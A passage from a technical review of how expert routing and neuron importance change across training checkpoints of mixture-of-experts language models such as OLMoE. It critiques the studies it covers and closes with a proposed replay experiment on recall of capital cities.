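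A lower learning rate should leave more assignments intact over the same number of updates, because with an optimizer of the Adam family, each update changes a weight by an amount roughly proportional to the rate. The audio model trained at 0.000001, a tenth of the peak rate in Moonlight's fine-tuning. None of these studies varied the rate and counted the assignments that changed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

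The effect of the tuning data on routing is equally uncertain. The small bilingual model changed its routing when German first appeared, and fine-tuning on an unfamiliar language or format might also change routing. OLMoE's tuning data was more familiar, since its pretraining already included code and mathematics. Lee and colleagues measured overlap only on text like their tuning data, where routing probably changed most. Routing on ordinary web pages may have changed less.

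OLMoE would be a good model for separating these effects because its weights from before and after post-training are public. Researchers could run the same web pages and instructions through both versions and calculate the overlap for each layer. The web-page results would be directly comparable with the 60% and 80% saturation measured during pretraining.

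## What keeps changing after routing settles

Several studies have used OLMoE's checkpoints to track properties that saturation and stability figures don't measure. The neurons inside the experts change a great deal, while some properties of the experts as a group hardly change.

### Scoring the neurons inside experts

A neuron here is one unit in an expert's hidden layer. OLMoE has 1,024 of them in each expert and 65,536 in each layer. Zhou and colleagues score a neuron by the size of what it adds to the layer's output on text from one domain:

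$$I_{e,i} = \lVert v_{e,i} \rVert \sqrt{\sum_{x} \big(p_e(x)\, a_{e,i}(x)\big)^2}$$

Here $a_{e,i}(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in expert $e$ on token $x$, $v_{e,i}$ is the neuron's column in the expert's output matrix, and $p_e(x)$ is the expert's gate weight, which is zero if the router does not send $x$ to that expert. For example, suppose an expert receives two tokens with gate weights of 0.5 and 0.1. If one of its neurons has activations of 2 and 3 on those tokens and an output column of length 1.5, the neuron's score is $1.5 \times \sqrt{1.0^2 + 0.3^2}$, or about 1.57.

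The score depends on both routing and the expert's own weights, so it can change because the neuron changed, because different tokens reached the expert, or because the gate weights changed.

A finished model depends on its high-scoring neurons. In the instruction-tuned OLMoE, zeroing the 10% of neurons that scored highest for code lowered the result on HumanEval, a programming test, from 37.2% to 0. Zeroing the top 10% for mathematics lowered the result on GSM8K, a math test, from 68.2% to 0, while zeroing a random 10% lowered it only to about 54%.

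### Neighboring checkpoints and the whole run

Zhou and colleagues scored every neuron at 34 OLMoE checkpoints, from 20 billion to 5 trillion tokens, and at 7 OpenMoE checkpoints, from 200 billion to 1.1 trillion. They used the same 64 documents from each of 11 domains at each checkpoint. For each domain and layer, they ranked the neurons at two checkpoints and computed the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also added up the scores within each expert and compared the expert rankings in the same way. The table gives the median correlation between neighboring checkpoints and the mean correlation between the first and last.

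| Rank correlation | OLMoE neurons | OLMoE experts | OpenMoE neurons | OpenMoE experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighboring checkpoints | 0.939 | 0.990 | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| First and last checkpoints | 0.337 | 0.433 | 0.450 | 0.526 |

Between neighboring checkpoints, neurons changed rank more than experts did in 99% of the OLMoE comparisons and 76% of the OpenMoE ones. The paper's main claim about training, that neurons keep reorganizing while the experts look stable, is based on this result. An expert's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, so it can stay the same while they change. If two neurons swap scores of 3 and 1, for example, they still add 4 to the total.

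The second row of the table weakens that contrast. Over the whole run, OLMoE's expert ranking changed nearly as much as its neuron ranking. The experts look stable only because the comparison is between neighboring checkpoints, and adjacent-checkpoint stability has the same problem.

A rough calculation shows that changes to OLMoE's neurons and experts add up differently. If the changes in each interval were independent of earlier ones, the correlations would approximately multiply. For neurons, 33 intervals at 0.939 would leave a correlation of about 0.13, but the measured value is 0.337, so either many changes reverse or part of the ranking is permanent. For experts, 33 intervals at 0.990 would leave about 0.71, but the measured value is only 0.433. A few large early changes or a slow drift in a consistent direction could explain that shortfall.

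Zhou and colleagues also ranked the experts by the number of tokens they received from each domain. The rankings at the first and last checkpoints had a correlation of 0.543 in OLMoE and only 0.190 in OpenMoE. The OLMoE correlation is compatible with its saturation results, in which even the most settled layers replaced about 40% of their assignments after the first checkpoint. The OpenMoE correlation is another sign that its routing changed more than its steady preferences for "ed" and "an" suggest. However, OpenMoE caps the number of tokens each expert can receive, so several full experts will have nearly equal counts, which may scramble the ranking.

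### Neuron changes under a steady load

Since the score depends on routing, changes in neuron importance could just reflect changes in routing. To check this, Zhou and colleagues looked for cases in which a domain's load on a layer barely moved between neighboring checkpoints but the neuron ranking changed. They measured the load shift as the total variation distance between the two checkpoints' distributions of tokens over experts. On one set of documents, 240 cases for OLMoE and 27 for OpenMoE had a load shift of at most 5% and a neuron correlation below 0.90. On a second set of documents, 209 of the 240 and 22 of the 27 met both criteria again.

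So large neuron changes can happen under a nearly constant load, and they are not an accident of the documents. They are not the usual case, though. The 240 cases are about 4% of OLMoE's 5,808 comparisons. More than a tenth of those comparisons, or over 580, had neuron correlations below 0.90, so most of the large neuron changes probably came with a larger shift in load. (Some may have dropped out only because the criteria also had to hold on each half of the first document set.)

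The more serious problem is that a steady load is much weaker evidence than steady assignments, as seen in the fine-tuned Moonlight models. When the load shifts by 5%, anywhere from 5% to 100% of the assignments may have changed. An expert that received different tokens from the same domain would use different neurons even if its weights had not changed.

The control therefore rules out a large shift in load as the explanation, but changes in routing could still explain the result. Rescoring the neurons on only the tokens that kept all their experts between the two checkpoints would come closer to isolating changes within the experts.

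Zhou and colleagues also split each change in importance into two parts. Let $m$ be an expert's share of the layer's total importance and $q$ a neuron's share of its expert's importance, so that the neuron's share of the layer is $P = mq$. With bars for averages over the two checkpoints,

$$\Delta P = \bar{q}\,\Delta m + \bar{m}\,\Delta q$$

If an expert's share rises from 0.40 to 0.42 and a neuron's share within it rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the neuron's share of the layer rises by 0.044. The change in the expert's share contributes 0.003 of this, and the change within the expert contributes 0.041. The contribution from within the expert was larger in all 267 selected cases, with a median of 78% of the total for OLMoE and 65% for OpenMoE. This is partly because the researchers had picked cases in which the experts' loads hardly changed but the neurons' ranks did.

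Comparing the direction of the changes on the two sets of documents gives better evidence that they are real. In the selected OLMoE cases, 71% of the neurons whose importance changed did so in the same direction on both sets, compared with about half expected by chance. Among the largest 1% of changes, 89% were in the same direction.

### The most important neurons

A correlation over 65,536 neurons gives the many unimportant ones as much weight as the few that matter most. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked instead at the most important 1%. They scored each neuron by how much adding its output raised the log-probability of the correct answer on 906 simple prompts, such as naming a country's capital.

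OLMoE reportedly settles into a stable importance profile in under 100,000 steps, or about 8% of training. This profile is the average importance of each of the model's 16 layers, and its correlation between checkpoints averaged 0.97. The set of neurons in the top 1% was far less stable. The Jaccard index between these sets at neighboring checkpoints was 17% at 200,000 steps and 44% at 1.2 million, which means that 29% and 61% of the top neurons carried over, compared with 1% by chance.

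Wang and colleagues interpret the index's fall from 27% at 70,000 steps to 17% as a dip between phases of exploration and consolidation. The spacing of the checkpoints may explain the fall instead, since the 200,000-step checkpoint is 100,000 steps from its neighbor and the earlier checkpoints were much closer together. The later rise is more informative, although OLMoE's falling learning rate probably contributed to it.

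In OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same institute, the index was only 5% at 600,000 steps. Stable routing may partly explain the difference, since it gives each neuron a more consistent set of tokens. Routing can also increase the overlap mechanically. A neuron can score on a prompt only if the router chooses its expert, so if the same experts keep handling these prompts, the top neurons come from a smaller pool. The two models also differed in training data and size.

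### Domain specialization keeps its strength

The neurons each domain uses keep changing, but the amount of difference between domains stays the same. At every checkpoint, Zhou and colleagues took the top 6.25% of each layer's neurons for each domain. They compared this set with the set from other documents in the same domain and with the sets from other domains.

At OLMoE's first checkpoint, two samples from the same domain shared 70.5% of their neurons, while two from different domains shared 20.8%, a gap of 49.7 percentage points. The gap stayed between 48 and 50 points for the rest of pretraining. Domains using different experts doesn't fully explain it, because documents from the same domain shared far more neurons than chance would predict at every checkpoint, even after allowing for how many neurons each expert contributed.

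OpenMoE's gap was also fairly constant, at 30 to 35 points, but its specialized neurons became more concentrated. For each domain, the researchers identified the experts that held a disproportionate number of the neurons used only by that domain. These experts held 49% of such neurons after 200 billion training tokens and 63% after 1.1 trillion. In OLMoE, this share stayed around 70%.

A measure of how specialized a model is could therefore stay flat over trillions of tokens while training replaces much of the mechanism that produces the specialization.

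### Neurons after pretraining

Zhou and colleagues followed OLMoE and Instella-MoE through post-training in the same way. The last step in the table produces the final instruction-tuned model for OLMoE and the reasoning model for Instella.

| Rank correlation (median) | OLMoE neurons | OLMoE experts | Instella neurons | Instella experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to supervised fine-tuning | 0.972 | 0.989 | 0.853 | 0.915 |
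| Supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Preference optimization to final model | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Nearly all of the change happened in the first step. Later changes were tiny, and in Instella their direction was not very consistent across sets of documents.

According to the paper, post-training largely preserves the neuron rankings, with an overall median above 0.99 for both models. The median is high because two of the three steps barely change the rankings. Instella's fine-tuning step, at 0.853, changed them more than a typical 150-billion-token interval of OLMoE's pretraining did, and more than either transition between Instella's earlier training stages.

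Routing also changed during fine-tuning. When Instella's experts were ranked by tokens received, the rankings before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.788, compared with 0.908 when they were ranked by total importance. Load was therefore less stable than the experts' contributions, the reverse of the pattern the paper emphasizes for pretraining. The shift in load fits the Moonlight result, in which about half of the assignments changed during fine-tuning. These tests used plain text without a chat format, so the change on actual conversations could be larger.

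### Routing pathways and generalization

The routes of different passages can also become more or less alike during training. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, link this to grokking, in which a model improves on new problems long after it has fitted its training data. They used ten evenly spaced OLMoE checkpoints and 10,000 training passages from each of four areas: mathematics, code, commonsense and organic chemistry.

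For each passage and layer, they averaged the router's weights over all tokens, ranked the experts, and kept the top ones until their weights added up to 0.7. A passage's pathway is the ordered list of these experts across all layers. The distance between two pathways is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.

The average distance between passages was low early in training, then rose, and fell again after the loss on those passages had leveled off. Distances between mathematics and code passages showed no such decline, so it was not a general change affecting all text. A second measure, pathway consistency, tracks how similar the weighted router rows are from one layer to the next, and Li and colleagues report that it rose. (Their printed formula subtracts the similarity from 1, which would make consistency fall. The reported correlations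 presumably use the similarity itself.)

The paper's main result is that both measures track accuracy on benchmarks. Across the four areas, the rank correlation with accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98 for pathway distance and between 0.92 and 0.99 for consistency. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation includes only checkpoints from after accuracy began to rise, and the reported values are what one would expect from about five checkpoints. With so few points, anything that moves steadily in one direction, such as the number of training steps, will correlate almost perfectly with accuracy. The measures gave similar results in a model with 55 million parameters, so the trend is not peculiar to OLMoE, but this doesn't solve the problem.

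It is also doubtful that the passages were memorized. Li and colleagues count a passage as memorized once its loss falls below a threshold and stays near its final value. For the chemistry passages, they tried thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0. At a loss of 2.0, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 14%, which is ordinary prediction rather than recall. OLMoE also trains on most of its data about once, so a passage can meet the criterion before the model has trained on it. And the analysis concentrates on test questions that the model answers correctly by the end, so accuracy on them has to rise at some point. It would be safer to say that benchmark accuracy kept improving after the loss on easier passages had flattened than to call the result grokking.

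The decline in pathway distance is compatible with early saturation because the two measures compare different things. Saturation compares one token's experts at two checkpoints, while pathway distance compares two passages at one checkpoint and depends on gate weights. Suppose that every token in two passages goes to experts 1 and 2 throughout training. In passage A the experts' average weights are 0.40 and 0.35, and in passage B they are 0.35 and 0.40. Ordered by weight, the pathways are "1, 2" and "2, 1", at a distance of 2. If passage B's weights later become 0.39 and 0.36, the distance falls to zero, although saturation stays at 100%.

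Even in the most settled layers, about a fifth of each token's experts also changed after 40% of pretraining, which could allow pathways to converge considerably. The differences between layers fit this explanation fairly well, since pathway distance fell most in the early layers, particularly layers 0 to 3, which saturate late. The distance increased in the last layer, although late layers settle early, so changes in gate weights may matter more there. Computing saturation on the same passages would show how much of the convergence comes from new assignments.

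Part of the decline could still be an artifact. If the router's weights become more concentrated, fewer experts are needed to reach 0.7, so the pathways get shorter, and shorter pathways have smaller distances. Li and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.24) between the spread of the weights and pathway distance, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole decline. Dividing each distance by the length of the pathways would show whether it contributes.

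The same paper compares how quickly the overall size of the weights changes in different parts of OLMoE. Between early and late training, this rate fell most in the routers, less in attention, and least in the experts. This is the most direct support for the idea that routers settle while experts keep learning, though the measure would miss weights that change direction without changing size.

None of this establishes that converging pathways cause better generalization. Li and colleagues prove that simpler routing gives a better bound on the error of a one-layer model, but their proof compares fixed routers and doesn't cover one that reorganizes during training. A small experiment in *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) suggests that a learned router helps but isn't necessary. Models with four experts learned modular addition, a standard test for grokking. With learned routing, all five runs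 generalized, after a median of about 10,000 passes through the data. With a frozen random router, four of five did, after a median of about 27,500. Using ordinary dropout instead of experts brought the median down to about 2,100.

### Moral content in every expert

Researchers can also follow experts through training by testing what information their outputs contain. *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) did this for moral content at 11 OLMoE checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 1.2 million. It used 240 pairs of English sentences, one with moral content and one neutral, such as offering a stranded person shelter and offering a lost person directions. Each of the 1,024 experts had its own linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the expert's output to tell the two kinds of sentence apart.

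The probes in the best layer already averaged 92.1% accuracy at step 5,000, and they averaged 93.7% at step 1.2 million. Accuracy was also nearly uniform across experts. In the final model, it was at least 84% for every expert in the best layer. No group of "moral experts" appeared at any checkpoint.

Reblitz-Richardson measured this uniformity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts score the same. It stayed between 0.012 and 0.018 in the best layer, and the paper suggests that strong specialization would give more than 0.20. That threshold can't be right, because accuracies between 50% and 100% give a Gini coefficient of at most about 0.17. If three of 64 experts scored 100% and the rest scored 50%, it would be 0.04. The observed values are lower than that, and the 84% minimum shows more directly that the experts score alike.

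The five most accurate experts changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next, with an average Jaccard index of about 0.09. The paper puts the chance level at 0.08, but for two random sets of five out of 64 it is about 0.045, so the same experts may be slightly more likely than chance to stay in the top five. Ten comparisons are too few to tell. The ranking is probably mostly noise, so the turnover is not evidence that the experts changed. With 96 test sentences, an accuracy of 93% has a sampling error of about 2.6 percentage points, close to the 2.8-point standard deviation of the experts' scores in the final model's best layer.

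The larger limits come from how the probes get their input. Reblitz-Richardson bypassed the router and ran all 64 experts on every sentence, including experts the router would never have chosen for it. Each expert also received the average of the sentence's token states, though experts normally process tokens one at a time. The probes measure whether an expert's output preserves a distinction already present in the hidden state. An expert with random weights might preserve it too, and running the same test on such experts would show how much of the 92% comes from what the experts learned.

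The result therefore doesn't conflict with the specialized neurons that Zhou and colleagues found. An expert can pass on information about moral content without contributing much to how the model handles it. The result also covers only one kind of content, in one language and one model. Code or Chinese text, which the router treats much more distinctively, might give different results.

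## Using settled routing to track learned mechanisms across training

The studies of OLMoE's neurons, pathways and probes compare a model's internals across many checkpoints. Such work belongs to developmental interpretability, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms form over training. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) set out the agenda. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), lists two of the field's questions: whether capabilities develop through phase transitions, and which stages come before a given mechanism forms. To answer them, researchers have to match parts of one checkpoint with parts of another. Settled routing might help, because if an expert keeps receiving the same tokens, researchers can look for a mechanism in that expert at each checkpoint.

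### The main tools

Probes are the simplest tool. *Probing Across Time* (2021) applied them to successive checkpoints of the language model RoBERTa to find out when it acquired different kinds of knowledge. But a probe can detect information before the model can use it. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), probes recovered the correct answer on all eight tasks at checkpoints where the model could not yet produce it.

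Circuit tests come closer to showing which components a model actually uses. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one computation, and researchers find it by disabling or replacing components and measuring what changes. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that components kept entering and leaving circuits during training, even as the circuits grew more like their final form.

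In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) ran such tests on OLMoE and two dense models. The mechanism was induction, in which attention heads help a model continue a repeated pattern by predicting B after "A B ... A". OLMoE already had at least five strong induction heads at its first released checkpoint, but the Jaccard index between those heads and the final ones was only 0.29. One early head's attention to the relevant token fell from 156 times the baseline to about the baseline. Disabling that head in the final model still lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on a test where the full model scored only 4 to 5%, because the head had taken over a different step of the same mechanism. A researcher who tracked only the original attention pattern would have wrongly concluded that the head had stopped contributing to induction.

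Sparse dictionaries look for concepts instead of components. They describe a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned list, where each feature ideally stands for one concept. Dictionaries trained separately on two checkpoints have no entries in common, so a crosscoder trains one dictionary on several checkpoints together. If $a_t(x)$ is the hidden state at checkpoint $t$, then

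$$a_t(x) \approx b_t + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\,t}$$

Feature $i$ has the same strength $f_i(x)$ at every checkpoint, but each checkpoint $t$ has its own direction $d_i^{\,t}$ for it. Training pushes the length of $d_i^{\,t}$ toward zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent, so the lengths show how the feature grows and fades across checkpoints.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tracked features across 32 checkpoints of the dense Pythia models. Many features emerged around step 1,000, and most lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. Since 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, a feature that emerged then and lasted that long survived nearly to the end. But feature directions before step 1,000 were almost perpendicular to those after it, and the directions kept rotating slowly afterward.

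A feature can also exist without mattering to a task. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) therefore estimated how much each feature contributed to choosing the right verb form at different checkpoints of three dense models. In Pythia-1B, a feature for the fragment "man" had 52% of its summed effect at 1 billion training tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. From the first two checkpoints alone, it would have looked as if the model had discarded the feature.

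The local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced for neural networks, needs no list of components or concepts. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings give the same predictions. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the trained model's. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

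$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\epsilon)\big)^{m-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient and $c$ and $m$ are constants. If two weights $u$ and $v$ have the loss $u^2 + v^2$, the low-loss region is a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $(u+v)^2$, the weights can move in opposite directions at no cost. The region is then a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and $\lambda = 1/2$. A higher coefficient means that the data constrain the weights more tightly.

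To estimate the coefficient, researchers sample weight settings near the trained ones and measure how much the loss rises. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used plateaus in this estimate to divide the training of a 3-million-parameter language model into five stages. Most stages matched recognizable changes, as the model learned common word pairs, then longer phrases, and then formed an induction circuit.

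The method is harder to use on larger models. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that the standard sampler moved Pythia-1B's weights by several times their own size, which changed the model's predictions. They restricted sampling to weights that preserved the predictions, and compared a related measure of curvature with the effect of disabling each component on a bracket-matching task. Changes in the two measures between neighboring checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51. Much of that correlation came from a trend common to the whole model, so curvature alone would often not show which component was forming.

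### Use on mixture-of-experts models

Researchers have applied probes and circuit tests to OLMoE's checkpoints, but Xu's tests covered only attention heads. Nobody seems to have trained a crosscoder across the checkpoints of a mixture-of-experts model, or estimated the learning coefficient of its experts.

In the closest attempt, *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a crosscoder on two finished five-layer models, one dense and one mixture-of-experts. The crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were nearly perpendicular. Chaudhari et al. concluded that the standard crosscoder exaggerates how much the models have in common. That may be true, but perpendicular directions are weak evidence for it, because separately trained models have no common coordinates and even a truly shared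 feature would probably point in unrelated directions. Checkpoints from one run avoid most of this problem, at least after the early rotation.

An expert's learning coefficient would also mix the effects of changes in its weights with those of changes in routing. If the router sends none of the test tokens to expert 5, that expert's weights can vary freely without affecting the loss on those tokens, so its coefficient is zero. The coefficient would rise once the tokens started to arrive, even if the expert's weights had not changed. Anyone using the coefficient to study experts would therefore also need a record of the routing.

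### The case for routing as a reference

Within one training run, expert 12 in layer 9 is the same block of weights at every checkpoint. The same is true of attention heads and of the neurons in a dense model. With experts, researchers also have a discrete record of which tokens each block processed, so they can ask whether a mechanism changed because the router sent tokens to different experts or because the experts' computation changed.

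Let $M(w, r)$ be the strength of some mechanism when a model with the weights of checkpoint $w$ uses the expert assignments of checkpoint $r$. With 0 for an early checkpoint and 1 for a later one, the total change splits into two parts:

$$M(1,1) - M(0,0) = \underbrace{M(1,1) - M(1,0)}_{\text{rerouting}} + \underbrace{M(1,0) - M(0,0)}_{\text{changed computation}}$$

Suppose the strength rises from 1.0 to 3.0, and the later model reaches 2.6 when given the early assignments. Rerouting then accounts for 0.4 of the gain and changed computation for 1.6. Splitting the gain in the other order means giving the early model the later assignments. If that lowers the strength from 1.0 to 0.9, rerouting accounts for −0.1 and changed computation for 2.1. The two results differ because the later assignments help only the experts that trained with them. Averaging gives 0.15 for rerouting and 1.85 for changed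 computation, but the difference between the two results is also worth reporting.

This works only if routing is fairly settled. If early and late assignments were unrelated, $M(1,0)$ would describe a model whose tokens went to experts that had never learned to handle them, and we could learn little from its low score about how the mechanism developed. In OLMoE's most settled layers, the later model would have to change about 40% of its assignments to match the first checkpoint, and about 20% to match the checkpoint 40% of the way through training, so the second comparison is clearly safer.

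Even if few tokens keep all eight of their experts, an expert in those layers keeps on average about 60% of the tokens it received at the first checkpoint. Researchers following a single expert can therefore compare what it does to those tokens at the start and end of training.

Routing also has an advantage over feature directions, because it doesn't depend on the model's coordinates. If a hidden state $x$ and a router row $r_i$ rotate together, which multiplies both by the same rotation matrix $Q$, the score stays the same:

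$$(Qr_i)\cdot(Qx) = r_i \cdot x$$

A feature could therefore rotate as Ge and colleagues observed while its tokens kept their experts.

### How well the reference holds up

When each token goes to eight experts, a mechanism can move from one of them to another even if every expert keeps receiving the same tokens. In Xu's study of induction heads, much of the induction pattern moved between attention heads, although every head processes every token at every checkpoint. There is no reason to expect experts to keep their roles more reliably, so picking an expert early and assuming that the mechanism stays there would be a mistake. The split between rerouting and changed computation still works because it doesn't assume that any one expert keeps its role.

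The late changes in layer 0 and in the gate weights are easier to deal with. Researchers can leave layer 0 out of the reference, although its changes still affect the hidden states above it. They can record the gate weights and treat them as a source of change separate from the assignments and the rest of the model.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) raise a deeper objection in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, arguing that specialization is a property of the hidden states and not of the router. A router is a linear map, so tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. They confirmed this in five trained models, and also found that tokens with different hidden states could get either similar or different scores. If so, settled routing is only a sign that the hidden states have settled, and researchers might as well compare the hidden states directly.

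The objection is right that the information in assignments comes from the hidden states, but a record of assignments can still be a useful summary because it is discrete and unchanged by rotation. The greater concern is that settled routing is evidence only about the directions the router reads. An OLMoE router reads at most 64 of the hidden state's 2,048 dimensions, so a mechanism could change completely in the other 1,984 while every assignment stayed the same.

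The same paper has a practical lesson about what counts as the same input. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to much the same experts in everyday text and in code in the first layer, but to increasingly different ones in later layers. A reference for later layers should therefore use fixed passages and not a list of words. (The authors suspect that OpenMoE's context-independent routing came from too little training, which they did not test.)

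Experts may also respond to several unrelated things. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose each expert, then sorted the features by meaning into about 50 groups. In OLMoE's last layer, an expert's 20 features fell into 10.8 groups on average. They should fall into one group if the expert has a single narrow subject, and randomly chosen features would fall into about 16.6.

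A broad subject such as medicine could easily cover several groups, so a single group is a demanding standard, but 10.8 is still closer to random than to one subject. An expert's label or total contribution is therefore a poor guide to any particular mechanism, because a change in how the expert handles code could hide a change in how it handles place names. Measuring the expert only on inputs that engage the mechanism avoids most of this problem.

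Finally, expert numbers can't be compared across training runs. Swapping experts 5 and 9 along with their router rows leaves the model's output unchanged, so two runs could divide text in exactly the same way and still agree only at chance level when compared by expert number. Researchers could first match experts that receive similar tokens, but a good match may not exist. In the bilingual models trained on a constant mix, for example, routing depended on different distinctions under two random seeds. For now, routing can serve as a reference only within a run, and claims about how mechanisms usually develop need another way of comparing runs.

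### Gradual changes in toy models

Developmental interpretability often looks for stages, which are easiest to find when something changes abruptly. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* has been read as a hint that mixture-of-experts models change more smoothly. Its toy models compress two or three input features into one or two dimensions and reconstruct them. A model can ignore a feature, give it its own dimension, or let it share a dimension with others (superposition).

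In dense toy models, a small change in how often a feature occurs or how much it matters can make the model switch abruptly from one of these options to another. In models with two or three experts, most of these abrupt switches disappeared. Part of this difference may be due to chance, because in some settings different representations had nearly the same loss and the models switched irregularly between them.

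Each point on the paper's diagrams is a separate, fully trained model, and the data varies between points. These "phase changes" therefore happen as the data changes, not over time. A diagram could be smooth even if each model learned its features suddenly, so the result is relevant to training stages only by analogy.

Evidence from real training is mixed. Xu also tracked attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. In the dense model OLMo-1B, attention sinks jumped from 7% to 70% of all heads between two neighboring checkpoints. In OLMoE, they grew from 3.5% at 20 billion tokens to 42% at 104 billion, 51% at 419 billion and 76% at the end. This fits the idea that change is smoother with experts, but the share also grew gradually in Pythia-1B, which is dense. Each model's result comes from a single training run, and Ge and colleagues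 found both sudden and gradual features within the same dense models.

If mixture-of-experts models do change more gradually, methods that divide training at jumps or plateaus could miss real developments. It would be safer to report when a mechanism reaches, say, 10%, 50% and 90% of its final strength. Each expert should also be measured separately, because a layer average would hide the sharp steps that Liao and Kyrillidis's theory predicts.

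### A proposed replay study

The study proposed below, which nobody seems to have run, would test whether OLMoE became better at recalling capital cities because tokens went to different experts or because the model's weights changed.

Induction is better understood than factual recall, but its known parts are attention heads, so routing might hardly matter to it. Factual recall seems to depend more on experts. Wang and colleagues gave OLMoE simple prompts about facts and word relations and checked whether the right answer was among its top ten guesses. Disabling the most important 1% of expert neurons lowered the success rate by about 35%, while disabling the ten most important attention heads lowered it by less than 10%.

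The measure of recall would be the kind of score that Bayazit and colleagues used. For a prompt such as "The capital of France is the city of", it is

$$M = \log p(\text{Paris}) - \log p(\text{Rome})$$

averaged over many countries, each paired with a wrong capital. A score of 0 means no preference. The score can register progress before the model ranks the right answer first. Half the countries would serve to find the relevant experts and the other half to measure the effects, so that lucky choices don't inflate the results.

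The later model would be the checkpoint at step 1,200,000, the last one before the final drop in the learning rate. The early assignments would come from steps 5,000, 100,000 and 490,000, leaving out any checkpoint that does not yet give the right capitals a higher probability than the wrong ones. Step 1,195,000 would serve as a baseline for ordinary fluctuation, since replaying its assignments should do almost no harm.

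For each layer, the researchers would compute saturation between each early checkpoint and the later one on ordinary web text, corrected for the overlap expected from load alone. The prompts need separate treatment because they share nearly all their words, so most of them may use the same experts at a given position, and the expected overlap will be high. If the measured overlap is 80% and the expected overlap is 75%, the corrected value is only 20% (5 of the remaining 25 points). The corrected value shows whether routing differences between countries persisted, while the uncorrected 80% determines how much the replay will change.

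**Replay.** The researchers would run the prompts through the early model, record the eight experts chosen for each token in each layer, and make the later model use those experts with the later model's gate weights. Because OLMoE doesn't rescale these weights, the early eight experts would usually have a lower total weight than the later model's own eight. This would shrink the layer's output even if the early experts were suitable, so the researchers would scale their weights up to the same total. They would replay one layer at a time, then all layers with and without layer 0, to find where any harm arises.

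**Controls.** Replaying the later model's own assignments checks the code, since it should reproduce that model's score exactly. The more important control replaces the same number of experts with others that the later router ranks about as highly as the early ones. Random replacements would mostly rank far lower, so the early assignments could look good merely because the later router ranked those experts just below the ones it chose.

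| Effect of the early assignments on recall | Effect of the matched replacements | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm | Clear harm | The reassignments since then hardly matter to recall, and routing is a usable reference over this interval |
| Some harm | More harm | Rerouting explains part of the gain, and the split estimates how much |
| Clear harm | Equal harm | The early choices are no better than other near misses, so the reference fails over this interval |
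| Little harm | Little harm | Recall doesn't depend on these choices, and the test needs another mechanism |
| Improvement | Any | The later assignments are worse for recall, perhaps because of load balancing or the needs of other text |

The reverse replay, which runs the early model with the later assignments, would complete the split between changed routing and changed computation. Changed computation would still include changes in attention and the embeddings, as well as in the experts. Putting early experts into the later model would not isolate the experts' effect, because the hidden states they were trained on may have rotated since.

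A second measurement would test whether the mechanism stays in the same experts. At both checkpoints, the researchers would disable each expert in turn, only on tokens that it processes at both, and record how much $M$ falls. If the same experts matter at both checkpoints, researchers can use an expert's number to locate this mechanism in each. If different experts matter even though the tokens still go to the same experts, recall has moved between experts, as induction moved between heads, and researchers could not have detected the move from saturation figures.
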